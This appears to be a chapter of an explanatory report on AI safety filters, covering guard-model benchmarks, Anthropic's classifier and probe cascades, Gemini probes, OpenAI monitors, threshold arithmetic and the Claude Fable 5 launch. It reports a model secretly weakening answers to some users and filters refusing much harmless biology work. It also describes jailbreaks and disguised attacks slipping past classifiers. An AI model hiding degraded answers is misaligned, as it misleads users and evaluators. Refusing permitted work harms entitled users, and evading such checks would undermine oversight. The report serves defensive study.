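A service can also run several specialized filters at once. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a set of prompted or fine-tuned Claude models that each check for one type of harm during a conversation. False alarms can add up across filters. Ten filters that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless conversations could together flag nearly 1% of them.

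### Openly released guard models

Developers who don't want to train a filter can download one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, compared open guard models on nine safety benchmarks, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful cases the guard catches, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of harmful cases it misses. A guard that catches 80 of 100 harmful cases and raises 20 false alarms scores 160/200, or 80%. The table gives results for some of the models, with the average time per verdict.

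| Guard model | F1 on requests | F1 on replies | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 65.5 | 64.4 | 62 |
| WildGuard | 77.8 | 77.9 | 74 |
| ThinkGuard 8B | 78.8 | 79.5 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, loose | 80.7 | 78.0 | 33 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 83.7 | 78.8 | 54 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 76.6 | 81.1 | 54 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.0 | 81.0 | 792 |
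| RealGuard 8B | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 |

Larger filter models are not reliably more accurate here. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beats the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 on both measures and takes about half the time. "Loose" and "strict" are two ways of converting Qwen3Guard's labels into a yes or no. The loose setting does better on requests and the strict setting does better on replies, so a developer could reasonably use a different setting for each filter.

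GuardReasoner is slow because it writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. RealGuard, Liu and colleagues' system, replaces the written reasoning with a few passes in which the model feeds its internal state back into itself. The 8B version needs fewer than two passes on average. If an auditor wants an explanation, a separate small model writes one afterwards, adding about a quarter of a second. A language model rated up to 88% of these explanations acceptable, but an acceptable explanation may not describe the actual cause of the verdict.

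RealGuard's lead in accuracy is small. Its 8B version averaged 84.9 across three tasks (classifying requests, classifying replies and detecting refusals), while the 4B Qwen3Guard averaged 84.5. A developer choosing between them would learn more from testing both on the application's own traffic.

F1 scores from benchmarks are also a poor guide to false alarms in a real service, where harmful requests are much rarer. Suppose the guard in the example raised its 20 false alarms on 100 harmless cases. At the same rates, in a service with 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, it would catch 80 harmful requests but also flag 19,980 harmless ones. The same guard's F1 score would fall from 80% to 0.8%.

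### Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of a family of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work on the great majority of harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

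The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out what the filters should allow and block. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is on the permitted side, so the bleach question should pass. Purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden side. Anthropic turns these rules into a filter in several steps:

1. A language model without harmlessness training writes requests and replies that cover both sides of the constitution.
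2. Other programs translate and reword them, and add known kinds of jailbreak.
3. A model generates new attacks as further training examples.
4. The developers add a large pool of harmless requests and replies to reduce false alarms.
5. They fine-tune language models on all of this to act as classifiers.

If a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real examples of misuse.

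The 2025 system had an input classifier and a streaming output classifier. At every token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would turn out harmful, and the system stopped the reply if the estimate crossed a threshold. The training loss for a reply with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) was

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ CE( y, pₜ )

where pₜ is the estimate after token t. CE is the cross-entropy, −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. The first term keeps the classifier practised at predicting text, which helps prevent it from fitting the labels too narrowly.

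In automated tests with attacks that the classifiers had not trained on, a Claude model with the classifiers refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack a guarded model, for rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten target questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the test used an earlier prototype, built on a larger model, that refused far more harmless requests, so the 0.38-point figure does not apply to it. The test also exposed a software error that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, so a streaming filter needs testing for how quickly it stops a reply.

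### Reading the request and reply together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the next versions of Anthropic's filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing had found attacks that got past a pair of filters, one reading requests and the other reading replies. These attacks also tended to make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Since the drop varied this much, an attacker who keeps looking may find a method that reduces accuracy even less.

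The first change replaced both filters with one exchange classifier. It reads the request before the model starts, then checks the reply together with the request, in batches of tokens, as the model writes. Anthropic's existing input classifier could do this without special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier, and running it on replies made the safeguards use 50% more compute.

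### Cascades and what they cost

A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap filter on all traffic and sending only suspicious cases to an expensive one. Since the cheap filter blocks nothing by itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. If the cheap filter costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and the system escalates a share e of exchanges, the average cost is

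c₁ + e × c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second filter's compute is 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first filter uses 77% of this because it runs on all traffic. Reducing its compute could therefore save a lot, whereas escalating less traffic would save little.

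The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of this reduction came from engineering, since the updated version of the more compute-intensive classifier used about a third as much compute even without a cascade.

A serious weakness of cascades is that a second filter that takes more compute can correct the first filter's false alarms but never receives the attacks that the first filter passes. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested this with classifiers that rely mostly on word frequencies and run on ordinary processors. On familiar kinds of attack, the best of them came within one point of a fine-tuned language model's F1 score at about a fifth of the cost. But one such classifier passed 72% of attacks from unfamiliar sources with high confidence, so they never reached the second filter. Sending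 20% of the unfamiliar inputs to the second filter raised the cascade's F1 score only from 0.435 to 0.573.

The usual remedy is to escalate to the second filter, which uses more compute, whenever the first filter's score is uncertain. This does not help when the first filter gives a wrong answer with a high-confidence score. An operator can look for this problem by also sending a random sample of passed traffic to the second filter. If the second filter finds attacks in the sample, the first filter is missing them.

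### A probe that reads the model's internal states

The best first stage would cost almost nothing and still understand the text. An activation probe comes close, because it reuses computation that the deployed model has already done. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe. At token t, it takes the activations aₜ from every layer of the model, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability:

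zₜ = w · aₜ + b
pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

The total zₜ is a logit, like the raw scores behind the token distribution. A logit of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, a positive logit means a higher probability, and a negative logit means a lower one. For Gemma 3 27B, this kind of probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter guard model would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

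Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first is smoothing. Some harmless tokens produce a sudden high score, and in a streaming system a single false alarm ends the reply. During training, the probe therefore uses the average logit over the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 12 and the 15 before it score −3, the average is (12 − 45)/16, or about −2, and the probe stays below zero. Sixteen tokens in a row at 2 would give an average of 2. In deployment, the system uses a running average instead:

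new average = k × current logit + (1 − k) × previous average

This has a similar effect, with k between 0 and 1, and requires storing only one number per reply.

The second change concerns harmless openings. Training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge every token. Suppose two replies begin with the same paragraph on how factories make bleach. One continues with advice on storage, and the other with instructions for making a poison. The first has the label 0 and the second 1, so for the shared paragraph an ordinary loss averages

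−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.5. The probe would learn to call a harmless paragraph 50% likely to be harmful because of what sometimes follows it.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token's loss a weight that depends on the probe's own smoothed logit, z̄ₜ:

loss = Σₜ uₜ × CE( y, σ(z̄ₜ) ), with uₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

Here σ converts a logit to a probability. The weights are a softmax over the tokens of the exchange, with temperature τ = 1. If the tokens in the opening paragraph have a smoothed logit of −4 and those in the poison instructions have 3, each token in the instructions has about 1,100 (e⁷) times the weight of a token in the opening. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it scores the instructions as harmful.

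In a harmless reply, the same weights penalize false alarms, because the token with the highest logit again carries the most weight and a high logit here is a mistake. This suits a streaming filter, where one confident error blocks the rest of the reply.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best version, which read every layer. Versions that read fewer layers did worse, as did versions that dropped either the smoothing or the weighting. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so it is better suited to escalating cases than to blocking them on its own.

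### Combining two scores

In the system that Anthropic built for production, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. With a first stage that is almost free, the average cost falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which is the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The system decides the escalated cases on a combined score:

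z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2 (88%) and the classifier gives −4 (2%). The combined logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 (33%). If the classifier gave 1 instead, the combined logit would be 1.55 (82%). Neither component determines the result alone unless it is much more confident than the other.

Keeping the probe's score helps because the two components make different mistakes. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. On the human attacks, the probe's ranking of exchanges differed more from the Haiku-based classifier's ranking than a second, smaller external classifier's did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either alone, while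 combining the two external classifiers gave only a modest gain. The researchers chose the best mixing weights on the test set itself, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

The comparison below covers four of Anthropic's systems. Compute is relative to the last-generation system, and a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

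| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. The January 2025 system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If the last-generation system added about as much, the production system would add less than 1%.

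Most of the drop in refusals came before the production system. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% with the 0.38 points of January 2025, but the last-generation system in the table was already down to 0.073%. The production system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which Anthropic recorded what the filter would have blocked.

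The vulnerability rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities, from the top row to the bottom. At the last generation's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the production system would have found about four, so finding only one could be partly luck. The target questions and rewards also changed between tests. The figures suggest that costs fell without a loss of robustness, but they are weak evidence for ranking the three newer systems.

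Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. Participants in the two-stage cascade's reward programme found none either, but expert attackers outside it found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a universal jailbreak is found therefore depends heavily on who is looking.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones, such as a request that includes several software repositories.

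Averaging explains much of the failure. Suppose 50 tokens of a prompt are harmful and score 6 each, while all other tokens score −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is 200/150, or about 1.3, and the probe flags the prompt. With 100,000 other tokens, the average is almost −1, and the same harmful request passes. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, can also spread its weight over too many tokens.

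MultiMax, their proposed remedy, takes the highest score that any token reaches and ignores the rest. The probe has several "heads", each with its own scoring vector v, and adds up their maxima:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ ( vₕ · yⱼ )

where yⱼ is the processed activation at token j. A harmful passage then counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. Unfortunately, so does a single harmless token with an unusually high score, and a longer prompt has more chances to contain one. If one token in a million caused a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger the probe 59% of the time.

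Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a brief passage can trigger it but a single token is less likely to. The table compares this probe with the alternatives on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each request without a probe.

| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed disguised attacks |
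|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts, so the number of heads needs testing too.

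Their cascade uses two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies prompts that score in between. In Anthropic's production design, by contrast, every high-scoring exchange goes to the second classifier. The Gemini arrangement avoids running a second model on obvious attacks, but it also means that no second model checks harmless prompts that the probe wrongly scores above the upper threshold.

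The selected probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. Combining it with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Passing 8% of prompts to Flash brought the error below that of either the probe or Flash alone. These comparisons have wide, overlapping error bars. The overall error also reflects the researchers' priorities, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. An operator with different priorities might choose another probe or other thresholds.

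The last column of the table is the most worrying. The selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised, and even Flash missed about a fifth. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Google has put probes based on this work into production anyway, which makes sense if they stop careless misuse with little compute and other safeguards deal with determined attackers.

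### A topic classifier followed by a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a two-stage cascade. A fast classifier first decides only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a language model trained to reason about safety decides which category on OpenAI's risk list, if any, the reply belongs to, and blocks high-risk replies. The classifier would flag a student's question about how vaccines work, but the second model would let the reply through.

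Recognizing a topic is usually easier than recognizing an attack, so a first stage that filters by topic may be harder to fool. However, it sends every harmless conversation about biology or security to the more compute-intensive check. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts directly. A topic filter seems best suited to a general service where few conversations concern the sensitive subjects, since on a platform for biologists it would escalate nearly every conversation.

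OpenAI runs two kinds of topic classifier, one of which uses the model's activations. If either flags a message, the system escalates it. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also monitor the reply as the model writes it. If they detect signs of coming harm, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. After a false alarm, the user still gets the answer, following a short wait. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model.

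A different monitor checks whether an agent is exceeding its instructions, such as by deleting files the user never mentioned. It examines the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes, because it runs asynchronously. Coverage also depends on how a developer connects to the model. For some requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation automatically, and OpenAI does not apply it to Astra in its older Chat Completions interface.

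### Review after the reply

A review after the conversation can run more slowly, use a stronger model and compare many conversations. Anthropic listed such offline monitoring separately from its real-time classifiers in a 2025 safeguards plan. Offline monitoring can lead to a ban, reveal a weakness in the filters or show how much got through while they were off, but it cannot withdraw an answer.

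One such review followed a failure at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had disabled both blocking and logging. Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The review was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed, so an operator who relies on later review should store conversations separately from the filter's log.

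The deployed model can also review its own conversations for harm, which is called self-assessment. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, at a false positive rate of 1%. If the stronger classifier would flag 100 of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment would catch 78 of them and also flag about 999 others, so the stronger classifier would agree with only about 7% of its flags. Such flags would be a poor basis for blocking replies, but a useful way to choose about 1% of conversations for closer inspection.

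The main objection is that the reviewer is not independent. When models in Uppaal and colleagues' tests judged requests they had answered unsafely, some repeated their mistake, and a misleading story that persuaded a model once may persuade it again on review. The 78% figure doesn't show how serious this problem is, because it measures agreement with another classifier and so would not reveal an attack that fooled both.

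For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same errors. However, safeguards that share a model do not always share its mistakes. Anthropic's probe reads the internal states of the model it guards, yet its scores overlapped less with an external classifier's scores than a second external classifier's scores did. A model that reviews its own replies may be more likely to repeat its mistakes, since it relies on the same judgement that produced the replies. An operator can measure this overlap by collecting attacks that succeeded, having people confirm the harm, and counting how many the model approves on review.

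## Setting filter thresholds and handling flagged requests

Most filters produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless ones. The right threshold therefore depends on what happens to users whose harmless requests are flagged.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests in a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 950 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct.

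An operator can halve the false positive rate either by building a better filter that catches just as much harm or by raising the threshold on the existing one, which usually means missing more harm.

| | Original filter | Better filter | Original filter, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 | 950 | 900 |
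| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.7% | 16% | 15% |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The false positive rate affects the share of flags that are correct far more than the catch rate does. If the original filter caught every harmful request, that share would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

The rate per request also understates how often people are falsely flagged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 50 harmless requests in a day has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, and an agent that calls the model 500 times to finish a task has a 39% chance. At 0.05%, the chances are 2.5% and 22%. These figures treat flags as independent, but false flags cluster among certain users. A nurse or a security engineer might trigger a filter several times a day, while a novelist might never trigger it.

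### Weighing the two kinds of error

Let F be the cost of acting on a harmless request, and M the damage that the system prevents by acting on a harmful one. If a request has probability p of being harmful, acting on it is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If M is 100 times F, the system should act on any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If M is 10,000 times F, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, the share of all requests that are harmful in the example. The system would then flag any request that looked at least as risky as average. For a potentially catastrophic harm, it can therefore make sense to block most requests on a subject until the filter can recognize harmless ones very confidently.

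The formula requires true probabilities, and a classifier's score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of harm, especially if half of its training examples were harmful. Operators can avoid this problem by comparing thresholds on labelled traffic. In the table, the higher threshold flags about 5,000 fewer harmless requests but misses 50 more harmful ones, so it avoids about 100 false alarms for each extra miss. Raising the threshold is worthwhile only if a typical missed request does less damage than 100 false alarms.

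F and M both vary by subject, so an operator should set a separate threshold for each kind of harm. Letting through an insult does much less damage than letting through a method for growing a pathogen. F also depends on what happens after a flag. If a false alarm only sends the user to a slightly weaker model, the operator can flag requests on much weaker suspicion than if the user gets no answer. M may shrink too, because the weaker model could still give an attacker some help.

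### Responses to a flag

| Response | Effect on the user | Effect on developers' software | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Gets no answer | Must recognize the refusal and show a message | That the request crossed the threshold |
| Stop mid-reply | Gets part of an answer | Must discard the fragment and repair the conversation | Roughly which passage caused the stop |
| Fall back to another model | Gets an answer, possibly a weaker one | Must accept a different model's output | The same as from a block, if the switch is visible |
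| Ask for clarification | Has to explain and wait | Needs a person available to answer | Which explanations work |
| Give verified users access | Meets fewer false alarms after applying | Must tie permissions to accounts | Little, but verified accounts become worth stealing |
| Log for review | Notices nothing | Needs no change | Nothing at the time |

Blocking is the simplest response, but an attacker can reword a blocked request until it passes, learning a little more about the filter from each attempt. A more detailed refusal helps both honest developers and attackers. Anthropic gives each classifier refusal a category, such as "cyber", "bio" or "general_harms", though the category may be blank. It also supplies a human-readable explanation, but the wording can change, so software should rely on the category.

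An operator can make probing more expensive by charging for blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, refusals before any output were free at first, but Anthropic now charges for them in three categories, including biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose the categories where it measures few false positives, and cybersecurity is not among them. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100, which would hardly stop a well-funded attacker.

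Stopping mid-reply can catch harm that was not apparent from the request, but it leaves more to clean up. The developer pays for the text up to the stop and should discard it. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* also tells developers to remove or reword the turn that caused the refusal, or the refusals will continue. Stopping an agent can leave a task half finished, with some files changed and others not.

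Asking for clarification is useful when a request's purpose is unclear. If someone asks how much chlorine gas is dangerous in a small room, the system could ask whether there has been an accident and give emergency advice at the same time. The answer is weak evidence, however, because an attacker can falsely claim to be a safety inspector. When the request comes from automated software, there may be nobody to answer.

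With verified access, operators judge the user rather than each request. This can remove most false alarms for a hospital or a security company, but applications take time, and independent researchers may find it hard to prove who they are. Operators can limit the permission to one subject. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to let selected biologists use the model without its biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on.

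Logging a request for review doesn't interrupt the user, so it can use a lower threshold than blocking. Reviewers' time limits how low that threshold can go. At two minutes per case, the 10,950 flags in the first example would take 365 hours to read, and the better filter's 5,950 would take about 198. Logging also requires the operator to keep conversations. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. Businesses that cannot allow any retention therefore cannot use these models.

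### What a fallback involves

A fallback model makes false alarms less disruptive, but it complicates the system. Anthropic lets developers name up to three fallback models or accept a default that depends on the category of the refusal. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. The user also gets a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded, so developers need enough capacity on that model for the number of flagged requests they expect.

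One false alarm can affect the rest of a conversation. After a fallback, the service stores a record of which model answered for about an hour, and usually sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model. This avoids repeated refusals, but the user may stay on the weaker model after moving to a harmless subject. These later replies also lack the marker that normally shows a model switch, so an auditor who counts only markers will underestimate how many replies come from the fallback model.

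When the filter stops a streamed reply, the fallback model continues from the text the user has already received. Without streaming, it starts over without seeing the partial reply. The streamed case is worth testing separately, because a fallback model continuing a harmful opening is in much the same position as a model under a prefilling attack.

Fallbacks can also distort evaluations. Inspect, the testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records a classifier refusal as a content-filter stop, but it also lets the evaluator name fallback models. If the evaluator does so, a score may partly reflect the fallback model's ability.

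### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic made these choices for a service with many users when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities). When a classifier flagged a request, the system notified the user and sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave a small group of security organizations and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filters.

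Anthropic set the filters cautiously so that it could release the model quickly. They caught most biology and chemistry requests, including ordinary ones. One reason for such broad filtering was a test in which Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained the Mythos-class models for this task. The same skill could help to develop a gene therapy or a dangerous virus.

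Anthropic reported that the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most of those sessions were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and the filters acted on 4% of sessions, at most one flagged session in 400 could be harmful. The average is also a poor measure of the effect on biologists, who would have encountered the filters in most of their work.

The broad filters offered strong protection in early tests. In an outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with no single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Bug bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

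People began complaining almost at once that the safeguards flagged harmless requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Users also described sessions that stopped mid-task, according to *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026). In August, one user joked that Fable 5 still would not explain how babies are made.

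### Hidden safeguards made visible

A different safeguard caused more anger. According to Fable 5's 319-page system card, which describes its safety testing, the system would answer some requests about building frontier AI models without using a fallback, but would weaken those answers without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the methods listed in the card: changing the prompt, using steering vectors to shift the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning a small part of the model.

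Anthropic estimated that about 0.03% of traffic would receive weakened answers, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could have been large. If they made up 0.1% of organizations and sent 0.1% of the traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. They probably sent more traffic than average, which would lower that figure, but the overall rate is still a poor guide to what they would have experienced.

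Hiding a safeguard helps security because attackers cannot easily tell whether a new wording has got past it. Anthropic gave a somewhat different reason. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical restriction would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. That explains why it wanted a restriction but not why the restriction was hidden, since a visible block would also have withheld the help.

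The hidden version also created problems that a visible block does not. A user who receives poor code cannot tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake, and may spend days building on that code. An independent evaluator could test the weakened model and publish the result as the model's true ability. False alarms would be harder to find, since users cannot report a flag they never see. Logging is also invisible, but it avoids these problems because it does not change the answer.

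Goldman describes criticism from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, objected to being underhandedly denied access to cutting-edge models for research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. Making the restriction visible would not have answered Howard's objection, which was about who gets to use the model.

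Anthropic reversed the decision by the next day. A spokesperson told Goldman the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and said it would make the safeguard visible. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers. The current documentation lists a separate refusal category, "frontier_llm", for requests that could help develop competing models. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it.

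### The July redeployment

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This is an extreme example of the difficulty with verified access, which can only be as selective as its identity checks.

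The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic argued that this bypass had reached only the "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks as a precaution. A margin gives some protection against small bypasses. Suppose a clearly harmful request scores 0.8, and an attacker rewords it to score 0.5. The reworded request would get past a filter with a threshold of 0.7. A threshold of 0.4 would still block it, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7. Anthropic had given Fable 5 a much larger margin than any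 earlier model.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the increase, so the trade-off is hard to judge.

By Anthropic's account, the change prevented little direct harm, since attackers could get the same help from other models. Under the cost rule, a small M does not justify many new false alarms. The main benefit may have been reassuring the government and restoring access to the model, which a count of missed attacks would leave out.

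The episode also showed that companies and governments had no shared way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, began to draft a scale based on four questions:

- How much further does the bypass take an attacker than existing tools, including weaker models?
- For how many different harmful tasks does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
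- How easily can other people find it?

The Amazon technique would score low on the first question. A scale like this could help an operator decide whether a new bypass justifies a stricter filter for everyone or only a narrow fix.

### The August change to the biology filters

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a filter update that cut the number of biology-related requests sent to the fallback model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. By then, the fallback model was Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

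Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised its biology classifier. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now usually reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

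The reduction shows that the launch filter blocked many requests that Anthropic itself considered safe, but not whether the new filter misses more harmful ones. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content (content with both beneficial and harmful uses), but it gives no miss rate. Harmful requests were probably a tiny share of the fallbacks, so a filter could stop catching many of them while barely changing the 85% figure.

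Whether the remaining blocks are false positives depends on how the term is defined. A scientist studying snake venom to develop a blood-pressure drug has a harmless purpose, and captopril came from this kind of research. But Anthropic wants the filter to catch dual-use requests, so it could count blocking the scientist's request as correct. An operator who reports a low false positive rate should say whether it judges harmlessness by the user's purpose or by the company's rules.

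Anthropic defends the filter's original breadth by pointing out that a narrower one would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months, leaving everyone without Fable 5, including the many users who never ask about biology. This is a reasonable argument for starting with a broad filter if the company narrows it quickly. The main biology update came about two months after launch.

Anthropic offers verified access for work that the filter still blocks. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that remain in place but are more permissive for biology.

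### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

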